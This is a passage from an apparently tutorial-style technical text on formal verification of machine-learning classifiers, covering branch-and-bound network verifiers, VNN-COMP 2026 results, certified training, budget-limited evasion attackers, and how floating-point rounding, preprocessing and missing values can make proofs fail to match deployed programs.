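Each network had two hidden layers of ten units. Karimi and colleagues write that networks took between one minute and three hours, but they also report a time of 34,101 seconds, or about nine and a half hours. At a tolerance of 0.00001, the mean time on the Adult data was over twelve hours. They also write that logistic regression took less than 5 seconds, but the means in their table go up to 25 seconds.

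These times cover a whole binary search of ten solver calls, so one call for the Adult network took about 57 minutes on average. Twenty units have 2^20 activation patterns, or about a million, so Z3 could have tried every pattern in that time at roughly 3 milliseconds each. This fits Katz and colleagues' report that general SMT solvers may go through all the combinations, though it doesn't prove that Z3 did so here.

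The formulas took much longer to solve for some people's data than for others'. For the Adult network, Karimi and colleagues report a spread of ±29,853 seconds, almost as large as the mean. Solving time also depended on the choice of distance. When they counted only how many features changed, the mean for the same network fell to 4,187 seconds.

Greater accuracy took comparatively little extra time. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller raised the mean time for the Adult network by 30%, from 34,101 to 44,470 seconds.

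The results are a poor guide to what is possible now, because Karimi and colleagues put less emphasis on speed than on showing that one off-the-shelf solver could handle many kinds of model. They ran everything on a single processor and named specialised network verifiers as the next step.

### Branch and bound

Most of the leading network verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They first compute a guaranteed limit on the scores for all permitted inputs at once. If the limit proves that the label can't change, they stop. Otherwise, they split the problem into two branches, often by assuming that an unstable unit is on in one and off in the other. They then compute new limits for each branch and discard any branch where the limits prove that the label can't change.

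Take a small network with one feature x between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(2x − 1)

S(spam) = h1 − h2

S(ham) = 0.6

The spam score is never above 0.5, so the label is always ham. A verifier can prove this as follows:

1. Interval arithmetic gives h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≥ 0, so the spam score is at most 1. This isn't enough, because ham scores only 0.6.
2. Sloping lines give a better limit. The line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above h1, and α·(2x − 1) lies on or below h2 for any α from 0 to 1. The spam score is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − α·(2x − 1). With α = 0 this can reach 1, and with α = 1 it can reach 3. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the limit is 0.75, which is the best these lines can do.
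3. The verifier splits on h1. If h1 is off, then x ≤ 0, so h2 is off as well and the spam score is 0. This branch is finished.
4. If h1 is on, then x ≥ 0 and h1 = x. With α = 0.5, the spam score is at most x − 0.5·(2x − 1) = 0.5. This is below 0.6, so the proof is complete.

The two units have four activation patterns, but the verifier needed only two branches. In the branch with h1 on, it did not need to determine whether h2 was on.

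If ham scored only 0.4, x = 0.5 would be a counterexample, since it gives a spam score of 0.5. Verifiers therefore often try a quick attack first, following the gradient of the scores toward a different label, and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to slopes like the α above, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds. The β refers to a technique for including each branch's assumptions in the calculation. The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, and uses MILP for some smaller networks. Computing the bounds mostly involves matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many branches at once.

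Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict as a clause and avoids that combination in other branches.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP 2026, the yearly competition for network verifiers, compared 13 tools on 3,373 queries in its regular track. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so one mistake cancelled fifteen successes. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks received 100. Ladner and colleagues report these results for five of the tools:

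| Tool | Score | Counterexamples found | Proofs | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

The winner answered 3,164 queries, or 94%. It also won the extended track of 245 queries. Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

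SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for comparison, runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but most of the difficulty evidently lies in finding proofs.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. The benchmarks also included the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. When Katz and colleagues first verified these networks, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu queries.

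The 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed in ordinary use, because several benchmarks excluded queries that were too easy. The CIFAR-100 image benchmark left out images that a simple bounding method could already verify. The vision transformer queries also left out most images for which an attack had succeeded. Time limits also varied, from 20 seconds for some sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

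### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times and nnenum 58 times.

Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real, except in borderline cases where rounding matters, but a false proof is harder to detect. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if a check confirmed it, and otherwise treated the reported proof as correct. If a counterexample existed but no tool found it, a false proof would have counted as correct.

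Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SAT ReLU uses formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The organisers are considering scoring future competitions against known answers. In the longer term, they want every "unsat" result to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

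One tool, SobolBox, reports "unsat" without a proof. It samples the network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave 204 such answers, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it. In a safety argument, however, these answers count only as test results, no matter how thorough the tests were.

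### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that its robustness becomes easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 images each. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to check whether any change of up to a given size to the pixel values could alter a correct label.

| Data | Largest change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
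|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the unfinished queries alone used almost 35 days of computing.

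The timeouts also make it impossible to rank the first two networks by robustness, because any of the unfinished images might be robust. The true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one. The lower figure in each range is the share the verifier proved robust. A researcher who compared only those figures could reject the more robust network.

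### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The competition's benchmarks show how little the number of parameters reveals about a query:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Range of inputs covered |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within the limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | a large region of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 per pixel value |
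| MetaRoom (indoor cameras) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera movements of around 0.01 mm |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | a whole square |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | from one pixel to the whole image |

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the hidden units. Halving every range gives 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2^3,072 for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. So splitting the inputs can work well for a very large network with two inputs but is infeasible for a much smaller image classifier. The lattice networks are also simple for their size of 67 million parameters, because most of the weights are zero.

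Karimi and colleagues' networks show a similar effect. The Adult network has about 640 parameters and the COMPAS network about 200, because their hidden layers are the same size but Adult has 51 inputs and COMPAS has 7. Solving took 190 times as long for the Adult network, which has three times as many parameters, although the two networks also learned from different data.

The size of the permitted change matters because it affects how many units are stable. In MetaRoom, which uses large networks, the camera barely moves. Many more units may switch in Cersyve's small networks because the proof has to cover every state the controlled system could be in.

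We can also make a network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that stable units become unstable. To see how this is possible, take the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 − b) from the two-unit message filter. Near the message (4, 200), its input lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so the unit is always on. Now replace it with

p = ReLU(x1 − b − 2)

q = ReLU(2 − x1 + b)

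h1 = ReLU(2 + p − q).

Since p − q always equals x1 − b − 2, the new h1 equals the old one for every message. But the inputs to p and q both range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the verifier now has to handle two unstable units instead of none. In the competition, the benchmark's time limit was three times as long for rewritten networks as for the originals.

Training also affects difficulty. In the certified-training test, the solver timed out on about 1.3% of images for the networks trained for changes of 8/255, far less often than for those trained for changes of 2/255. A larger permitted change usually makes the problem harder for a fixed network, but these networks had different weights. Training for the larger change greatly reduced their accuracy and probably made their units more stable.

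### Boosted trees and small networks on the same predictions

In November 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues compared boosted trees with ReLU networks on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The boosted models had 50 trees per label, and the networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Both kinds of model averaged about 93% accuracy on test data, so accuracy does not explain any difference in how hard they were to analyse.

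For each of 3,755 predictions, they computed one explanation of the kind that guarantees a new label over a whole region. This takes two passes over the features, one to find which must change and one to find which must stay the same.

| Model | Solver | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | MaxSAT | 2.098 s | 0.500 s |
| ReLU network | MILP | 0.310 s | 0.076 s |

Every run finished within the five-minute limit, and the slowest network query took 28 seconds. The network queries finished faster than the tree queries, the reverse of Karimi and colleagues' result for forests and networks. However, the two solvers work differently, and the tree times are processor time while the network times are elapsed time. The comparison therefore shows only that a small network can be faster to analyse than an equally accurate boosted model, not that networks are easier than trees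 in general.

Each network explanation needed about 53 solver calls, so a call took around 6 milliseconds. For Karimi and colleagues, a call took almost an hour on a network of similar size. We can't treat this ratio as a measured speed-up, because the queries, data and computers differed, and their formulas also contained a distance limit. But it does show that twenty or so hidden units are not a serious obstacle in themselves.

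Solving time can depend as much on the question as on the model. Ignatiev and colleagues also asked for *all* the ways to change the label with the fewest feature changes, using the same boosted trees and solver. Of the 3,755 runs, 428 reached the five-minute limit, and the mean time was at least 51.9 seconds. One completed run returned 17,697 solutions, and listing that many takes time even if each one is easy to find.

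### Attackers with a budget

So far, the limits on permitted changes have mostly applied to each feature separately. Real attackers may have to divide a limited amount of money or effort among several changes. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) describes such attackers as short programs. Each possible change has a cost and a condition, and the attacker can repeat changes in any order until the budget runs out.

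Suppose a sender has a budget of 10, removing a link costs 5, and waiting ten days costs 2. With r links removed and w waits, the limit is

5r + 2w ≤ 10.

The sender starts with six links and a 200-day-old account. Both units in the two-unit ReLU filter stay active, and spam's lead over ham is 5 − 2r − 0.4w, where r is the number of links removed and w is the waiting time in tens of days. The sender can use the whole budget by removing two links, which leaves a lead of 1, or by waiting 50 days, which leaves a lead of 3. No other change within the budget brings the lead below 1, so the filter always blocks the message.

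This proof fails if we replace the budget with separate limits of r ≤ 2 and w ≤ 5. Those limits allow the sender to remove two links and also wait 50 days, which gives a lead of −1. Doing both would use 20, twice the budget, so the sender can't carry out this attack. To avoid such false alarms, a verifier has to track inequalities that involve several features, which takes more work than tracking an interval for each.

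Calzavara and colleagues translate the model into a program as well and analyse the two programs together. Their tool, ML-Cert, computes an over-approximation of everything the attacker can do. These were the average times per input, in seconds, with the largest budget tested on each dataset:

| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wine quality | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
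| House prices | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Census income | 0.40 | 0.95 | 8.63 |

The order is the same as in Karimi and colleagues' results for the Adult data, but the gaps are much smaller. On the census data, the network took about 22 times as long as logistic regression, compared with almost 10,000 times in the Z3 experiment. The networks were also smaller, with one hidden layer of at most 12 units, and computing an over-approximation is easier than computing an exact answer.

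ML-Cert lost little accuracy. It produced nine false alarms for decision trees and one for logistic regression across all datasets and budgets. For neural networks, it wrongly flagged at most 2% of the safe inputs in any test. The reference set of attacks came from the decision trees, so it may have missed some that work on the other models. If it did, some of the alarms counted as false for those models were correct.

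Listing the attacks explicitly became impractical as the budget grew. For the decision tree on house prices, listing a representative set took almost four hours at a budget of 40, while ML-Cert took about six minutes. On the census data, each increase of 10 in the budget doubled or tripled the listing time.

Splitting the analysis into more cases sometimes saved time. ML-Cert can analyse inputs that meet a rule's condition separately from those that don't. For a network with eight hidden units on the house data, this reduced the average time from 9.50 to 0.85 seconds and the number of inputs flagged as vulnerable from 736 to 257. Given the actual input, ML-Cert can discard the cases that don't apply.

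Calzavara and colleagues also tested simple attackers who can change each feature by up to a fixed amount, regardless of the others. Intervals describe these attackers exactly, and an analysis based on intervals took 0.02 seconds per input for the house-price network and flagged 392 inputs. The more precise analysis flagged 277 but took 1.74 seconds per input. Calzavara and colleagues suggest running the fast analysis on all 2,161 test inputs and the precise one only on the 392 that it flags. This would cut the total time from about an hour to 12 minutes without losing precision.

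The type of attacker affected how running time grew with model size. For a decision tree on the census data, increasing the number of leaves from 256 to 1,024 raised the time from 0.64 to 1.01 seconds at the largest budget. Networks with 32 hidden units were difficult to analyse on all three datasets at the largest budgets. Against the simple attacker, the interval analysis of a 32-unit network on the census data took 0.07 seconds per input.

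## Whether the formula matches the program that runs

Most of the encodings so far use exact real numbers. Deployed classifiers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. They may also rescale the features, handle missing values or add a constant in steps that the formula omits. A proof about the formula holds for the deployed program only if, for each permitted input, the two give the same label.

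### How rounding changes a sum or creates a tie

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. This is enough to store every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but near 100,000,000 the format contains only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of the operations matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

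In exact arithmetic both results are 1. If this sum were spam's score minus ham's and ties counted as ham, the filter would deliver the message with the first order and block it with the second. Parallel programs may add the same numbers in a different order each time. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a reason results can differ slightly between runs.

Rounding can also create ties. A one-versus-rest model applies a sigmoid to each label's score, which never changes their order in exact arithmetic. But e^(−20) is about 0.000000002, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−20) to 1, and sigmoid(20) and sigmoid(25) both equal 1. If ham scores 20 and spam scores 25, the formula labels the message spam, while a program that lists ham first and picks the first of two equal values labels it ham. Any two scores above about 16.6 tie in this way, or above about 36.7 with 64-bit numbers.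 A program that compares the scores before applying the sigmoid avoids the problem.

### Tree tests close to a threshold

In exact arithmetic, an input of 0.1 passes the test x ≤ 0.1 and goes left. But a computer can't store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the library's trees convert all features to 32-bit numbers. But scikit-learn's *_tree.pxd*, the source file that defines a tree's nodes, uses 64 bits for each threshold, so the stored threshold is much closer to 0.1. The stored input is therefore slightly above the stored threshold, and the input goes right.

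XGBoost stores both the input and the threshold in 32 bits, so an input of 0.1 equals a threshold of 0.1. The strict test x < 0.1 is therefore false, as in exact arithmetic. But if an encoder copies the stored threshold, 0.1000000015, into the formula and leaves the input at exactly 0.1, the formula's test is wrongly true.

The same problem arises when developers convert a model to ONNX, a common file format for trained models. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that ONNX compares inputs and thresholds of the same type, so a converter may have to shorten the threshold to 32 bits. When it does, it should always round down. The largest 32-bit number that doesn't exceed 0.1 is about 0.099999994, and a 32-bit input passes the test with this threshold exactly when it passes the original test. If the converter rounded to the nearest number instead,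 the 32-bit input 0.1 would pass the new test but fail the original.

The message filter's tree does not have this problem, because 2.5, 30.5 and 365.5 have exact binary forms and the features are small whole numbers. Large whole numbers can cause errors, as in XGBoost's tutorial on exported models, where one feature stores dates as numbers such as 20180131. Between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even whole numbers, so this date becomes 20180132. The tree tests whether the date is below 20180132, which is true of the original number and false of the rounded one. An encoder that uses the original number gets a leaf value of 0.514, while the program uses −0.327. Half of the 18 training examples have this date.

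Rounding before the tree can also change the output. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* presents a model designed to fail, which rescales its features and then applies a regression tree. When the converted model did the rescaling in 32-bit arithmetic, some inputs took different branches and the output changed by as much as 191. Rescaling in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding just before the tree cut the largest difference to 0.00002.

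### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the deployed network, whose output also depends on the number format, the rounding and the order of operations. If that order can vary, the proof has to cover every output the program might produce.

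Careful rounding inside the verifier gives only the first guarantee. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic and round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact answer always stays inside the interval. Suppose such a verifier computes (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1. No step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1. But a program that adds the 1 first returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also adds first, its interval is 100,000,000 to 100,000,008 after the addition and 0 to 8 after the subtraction, which contains both 0 and 1.

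Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the program's result if it does the operations in the same order and number format as the program, but that the bounds can miss the result if the program may use any order. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't reliably find the smallest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

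None of the verifiers tested was practically sound. The test networks were designed to expose the weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how often proofs about ordinary networks fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding can invalidate the results of two verifiers.

### Margins, fixed environments and error bounds

One remedy is to prove that the exact lead is greater than E, not just positive, where E is an upper bound on the difference between the program's lead and the exact lead. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation normally has a relative error of at most u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of products, the total error is at most about k·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where k is the largest number of roundings that any term goes through. The bound holds for any order of addition if k is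 large enough to cover every order.

For the two-label filter with z = 2·x1 − 3b − 1, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 40 + 60 + 1 = 101. Taking k = 5 covers the division that produces b, the multiplication and the additions, so the error is at most about 0.00003. The exact score is always a multiple of 0.01, so the program gets the sign of every nonzero score right. At the seven inputs where the score is zero, b is a whole number and the arithmetic is exact. The formula and the program therefore agree on all 42,021 inputs.

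The bound is less helpful when large terms cancel. For the sum with 100,000,000, it allows an error of about 24 from two roundings, so it cannot confirm a lead of 1.

Another remedy is to keep the program's computing environment fixed. Szász and colleagues note that a verifier can follow the program's calculation exactly if the order of operations, number format and rounding never change. *TAO* (2025) reports that developers can make execution reproducible across graphics processors, but that this makes it significantly slower and takes significant engineering work. Its own method for checking somebody else's computation accepts results within an error limit for each operation.

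*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds bounds on floating-point error to a fast robustness check. The original check uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the lead can change per unit of distance. If the lead is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε can have a different label. For the two-label filter, with straight-line distance in x1 and b, L = √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The message (4, 200) has a lead of 1, so the original check guarantees that its label stays the same up to a distance of about 0.277.

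Floating-point programs have no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and requires, in outline,

lead > L·ε + E,

where E covers rounding errors at the given input and at every input within ε. The theory has a machine-checked proof, although the Python program that performs the check doesn't. It assumes standard rounding and functions such as ReLU that add no rounding error, which excludes sigmoid and tanh.

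Murray also tested whether the extra term is necessary, using three image classifiers and an older check that ignores rounding in the network. With ordinary training, the search found no certified test image whose label changed within the usual distance. It found false certificates for other inputs, but only at distances of 0.000002 or less. The search could have missed some, but rounding evidently wasn't a serious problem for these models.

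Murray altered the weights of a digit classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy barely changed, and the older check still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A check based on exact arithmetic can't detect these rounding errors, so its results are much less reassuring if the weights come from someone we don't trust.

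The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false, and it took milliseconds per input. On most models it certified nearly as many correctly classified inputs as before. It lost more on CIFAR-10, but measurements in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray also compared the new check with ERAN, the only other public verifier of this kind known to work on networks of this size. The new check certified more inputs on four of five image models, almost tied on the fifth, and was more than ten times faster.

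### Encoding the program bit by bit

We can also encode the program itself instead of bounding its rounding errors. Each 32-bit number becomes 32 true-or-false variables, and each operation becomes a circuit that computes the rounded result. Tools such as CBMC do this for C programs. CBMC unrolls the loops up to a limit, turns the assignments into equations over bits and converts these into clauses for a SAT solver. The resulting formula follows the program's order of operations, but it is much larger. For example, a full multiplication of two 24-bit numbers involves 576 one-bit products, while a linear formula needs one term for a weight times a variable.

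This precision can reveal behaviour that cannot occur in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a larger input of about 15.00000286 gives a smaller output of about 0.93749994. This happens because the second denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the larger numerator.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, took this example from NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their collection of 912 small C programs, each paired with a requirement that the program either meets or breaks. The correct answers come from several sources. For functions of one 32-bit input, a computer can try all 4.3 billion values. For some of the larger networks, Manino and colleagues had to rely on results from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

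They ran eight software verifiers with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% wrongly, and returned no verdict on the rest:

| Type of program | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
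| Networks built from SAT formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning networks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% |

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous kind of error. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but could handle only small networks. Of the networks built from SAT formulas, it solved all those with five variables, four with eight, and none with more.

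Some errors came from functions such as the exponential, whose code isn't part of the program. Manino and colleagues supplied code for them from an existing library, which eliminated almost all the wrong answers that CBMC and another verifier, Pinaka, had given on the affected programs. ESBMC solved slightly fewer programs than before, probably because it had more code to analyse. Newer versions haven't steadily improved. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while its 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

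The collection also gives a rough test of how much the mismatch matters in practice. Manino and colleagues translated networks from earlier verification competitions into C and reran the known counterexamples. For two of 208 requirements, none of the counterexamples still worked on the C program. This test can't detect new counterexamples that rounding creates.

### Counting inputs through C code

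Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021), in *QuantifyML*, use the same method to count the inputs that receive each label. Their tool writes a trained model as a C program, CBMC turns the program into clauses, and a solution counter counts the solutions to those clauses. CBMC adds auxiliary variables, so the counter has to count distinct inputs instead of distinct assignments to all the variables.

As in the earlier work on partial orders, a test set could be very misleading. A tree and a neural network, both trained to recognise strict orders on four elements, had identical test scores, with 92% of their positive answers correct. Over all possible inputs, only 10.7% of the tree's positive answers and 5.4% of the network's were correct.

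The counters couldn't handle neural networks with more than 16 features. Sixteen yes-or-no features give only 65,536 possible inputs, so we could get the same counts by running the network on each one. Counting is more useful for the tool's decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. Usman and colleagues took one image of each digit and let every pixel change by one grey level. For the zero, this gave 3.32 × 10^270 possible images, and the tree classified 66.67% of them correctly.

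For eight digits, sampling 10,000 of these images gave nearly the same share as counting. But for the digit 4, counting gave 99.99% and sampling gave 63.58%. Uniform sampling could not produce such a large gap by chance, so at least one of these two figures is unreliable.

### Why tolerances change the question

Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a reported counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of the VNN-COMP competition accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by less than a fixed tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, this meant that two contradictory answers could both be correct.

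The two-unit ReLU filter, for example, blocks a message with four links from a 200-day-old account but delivers it once the account is 225 days old. Suppose the sender can wait only until the account is 224 days old, so that b ≤ 2.24. Spam's lead over ham, 9 − 4b, is then at least 0.04, so "unsat" is correct. With a tolerance of 0.01, b = 2.25 also counts as permitted. The lead there is zero and a tie counts as ham, so the answer becomes "sat".

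Loosening a limit on the input works like an over-approximation. A proof still holds for the original limits, but a counterexample may lie outside them.

Since 2026, the competition has required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and check the output:

- If the output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof.
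- If the output meets it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise other tools.

The second rule protects tools whose valid counterexamples lie so close to a boundary that the reference program rounds them to the wrong side. It also allows two tools to score full points for opposite answers. Using the same reference program for every tool makes the decision reproducible, but that program rounds too, and another implementation might classify a borderline case differently.

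### Preprocessing, intercepts and missing values

Mismatches can also come from preprocessing and data formats rather than the precision of arithmetic. The two-label filter takes the account age in hundreds of days. If an encoder leaves out the division by 100 and uses b = 200 instead of b = 2, the score of (4, 200) changes from 1 to −593. The formula therefore has to include every preprocessing step, with the same constants as the deployed program. It also has to allow only values that the original data format can represent. If a solver treats a pixel's brightness as a real number, it may return a value between two grey levels. Saving the image rounds that value, and the saved image may no longer be a counterexample.

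Exported models can also be incomplete. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, since version 2.0.0 the library has estimated a constant from the training data and added it to the trees' output. The exported tree in the date example doesn't include this constant. Six of the 18 training examples have a positive label, so the constant is ln(6/12) = −0.693. For the date 20180130, the exported tree gives 0.514, which means a positive label, but the program computes 0.514 − 0.693 = −0.179 and outputs a negative label. XGBoost's configuration stores the constant as a probability, here 1/3, so the encoder must convert it to log-odds before adding it to the sum.

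Missing values need their own part of the formula. During training, scikit-learn and XGBoost choose a branch for missing values at each test. If a feature had no missing values in training, scikit-learn later sends them to the child with more training examples. An encoder can add a variable m that is true when x1, the number of links, is missing. The test x1 ≤ 2.5 then becomes m ∨ (x1 ≤ 2.5) if missing values go left, or ¬m ∧ (x1 ≤ 2.5) if they go right. Without m, the solver can't find an attack in which the sender makes a feature unavailable.

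To save memory, programs often store data in a sparse format that leaves out zeros, and XGBoost's trees treat those omitted zeros as missing values. For a message with no links from a 200-day-old account, the formula for the earlier boosted filter gives −0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −1.0, so the message is ham. If the same message arrives in sparse format and both link tests send missing values to the "no" branch, the program computes 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.9 and blocks it as spam.
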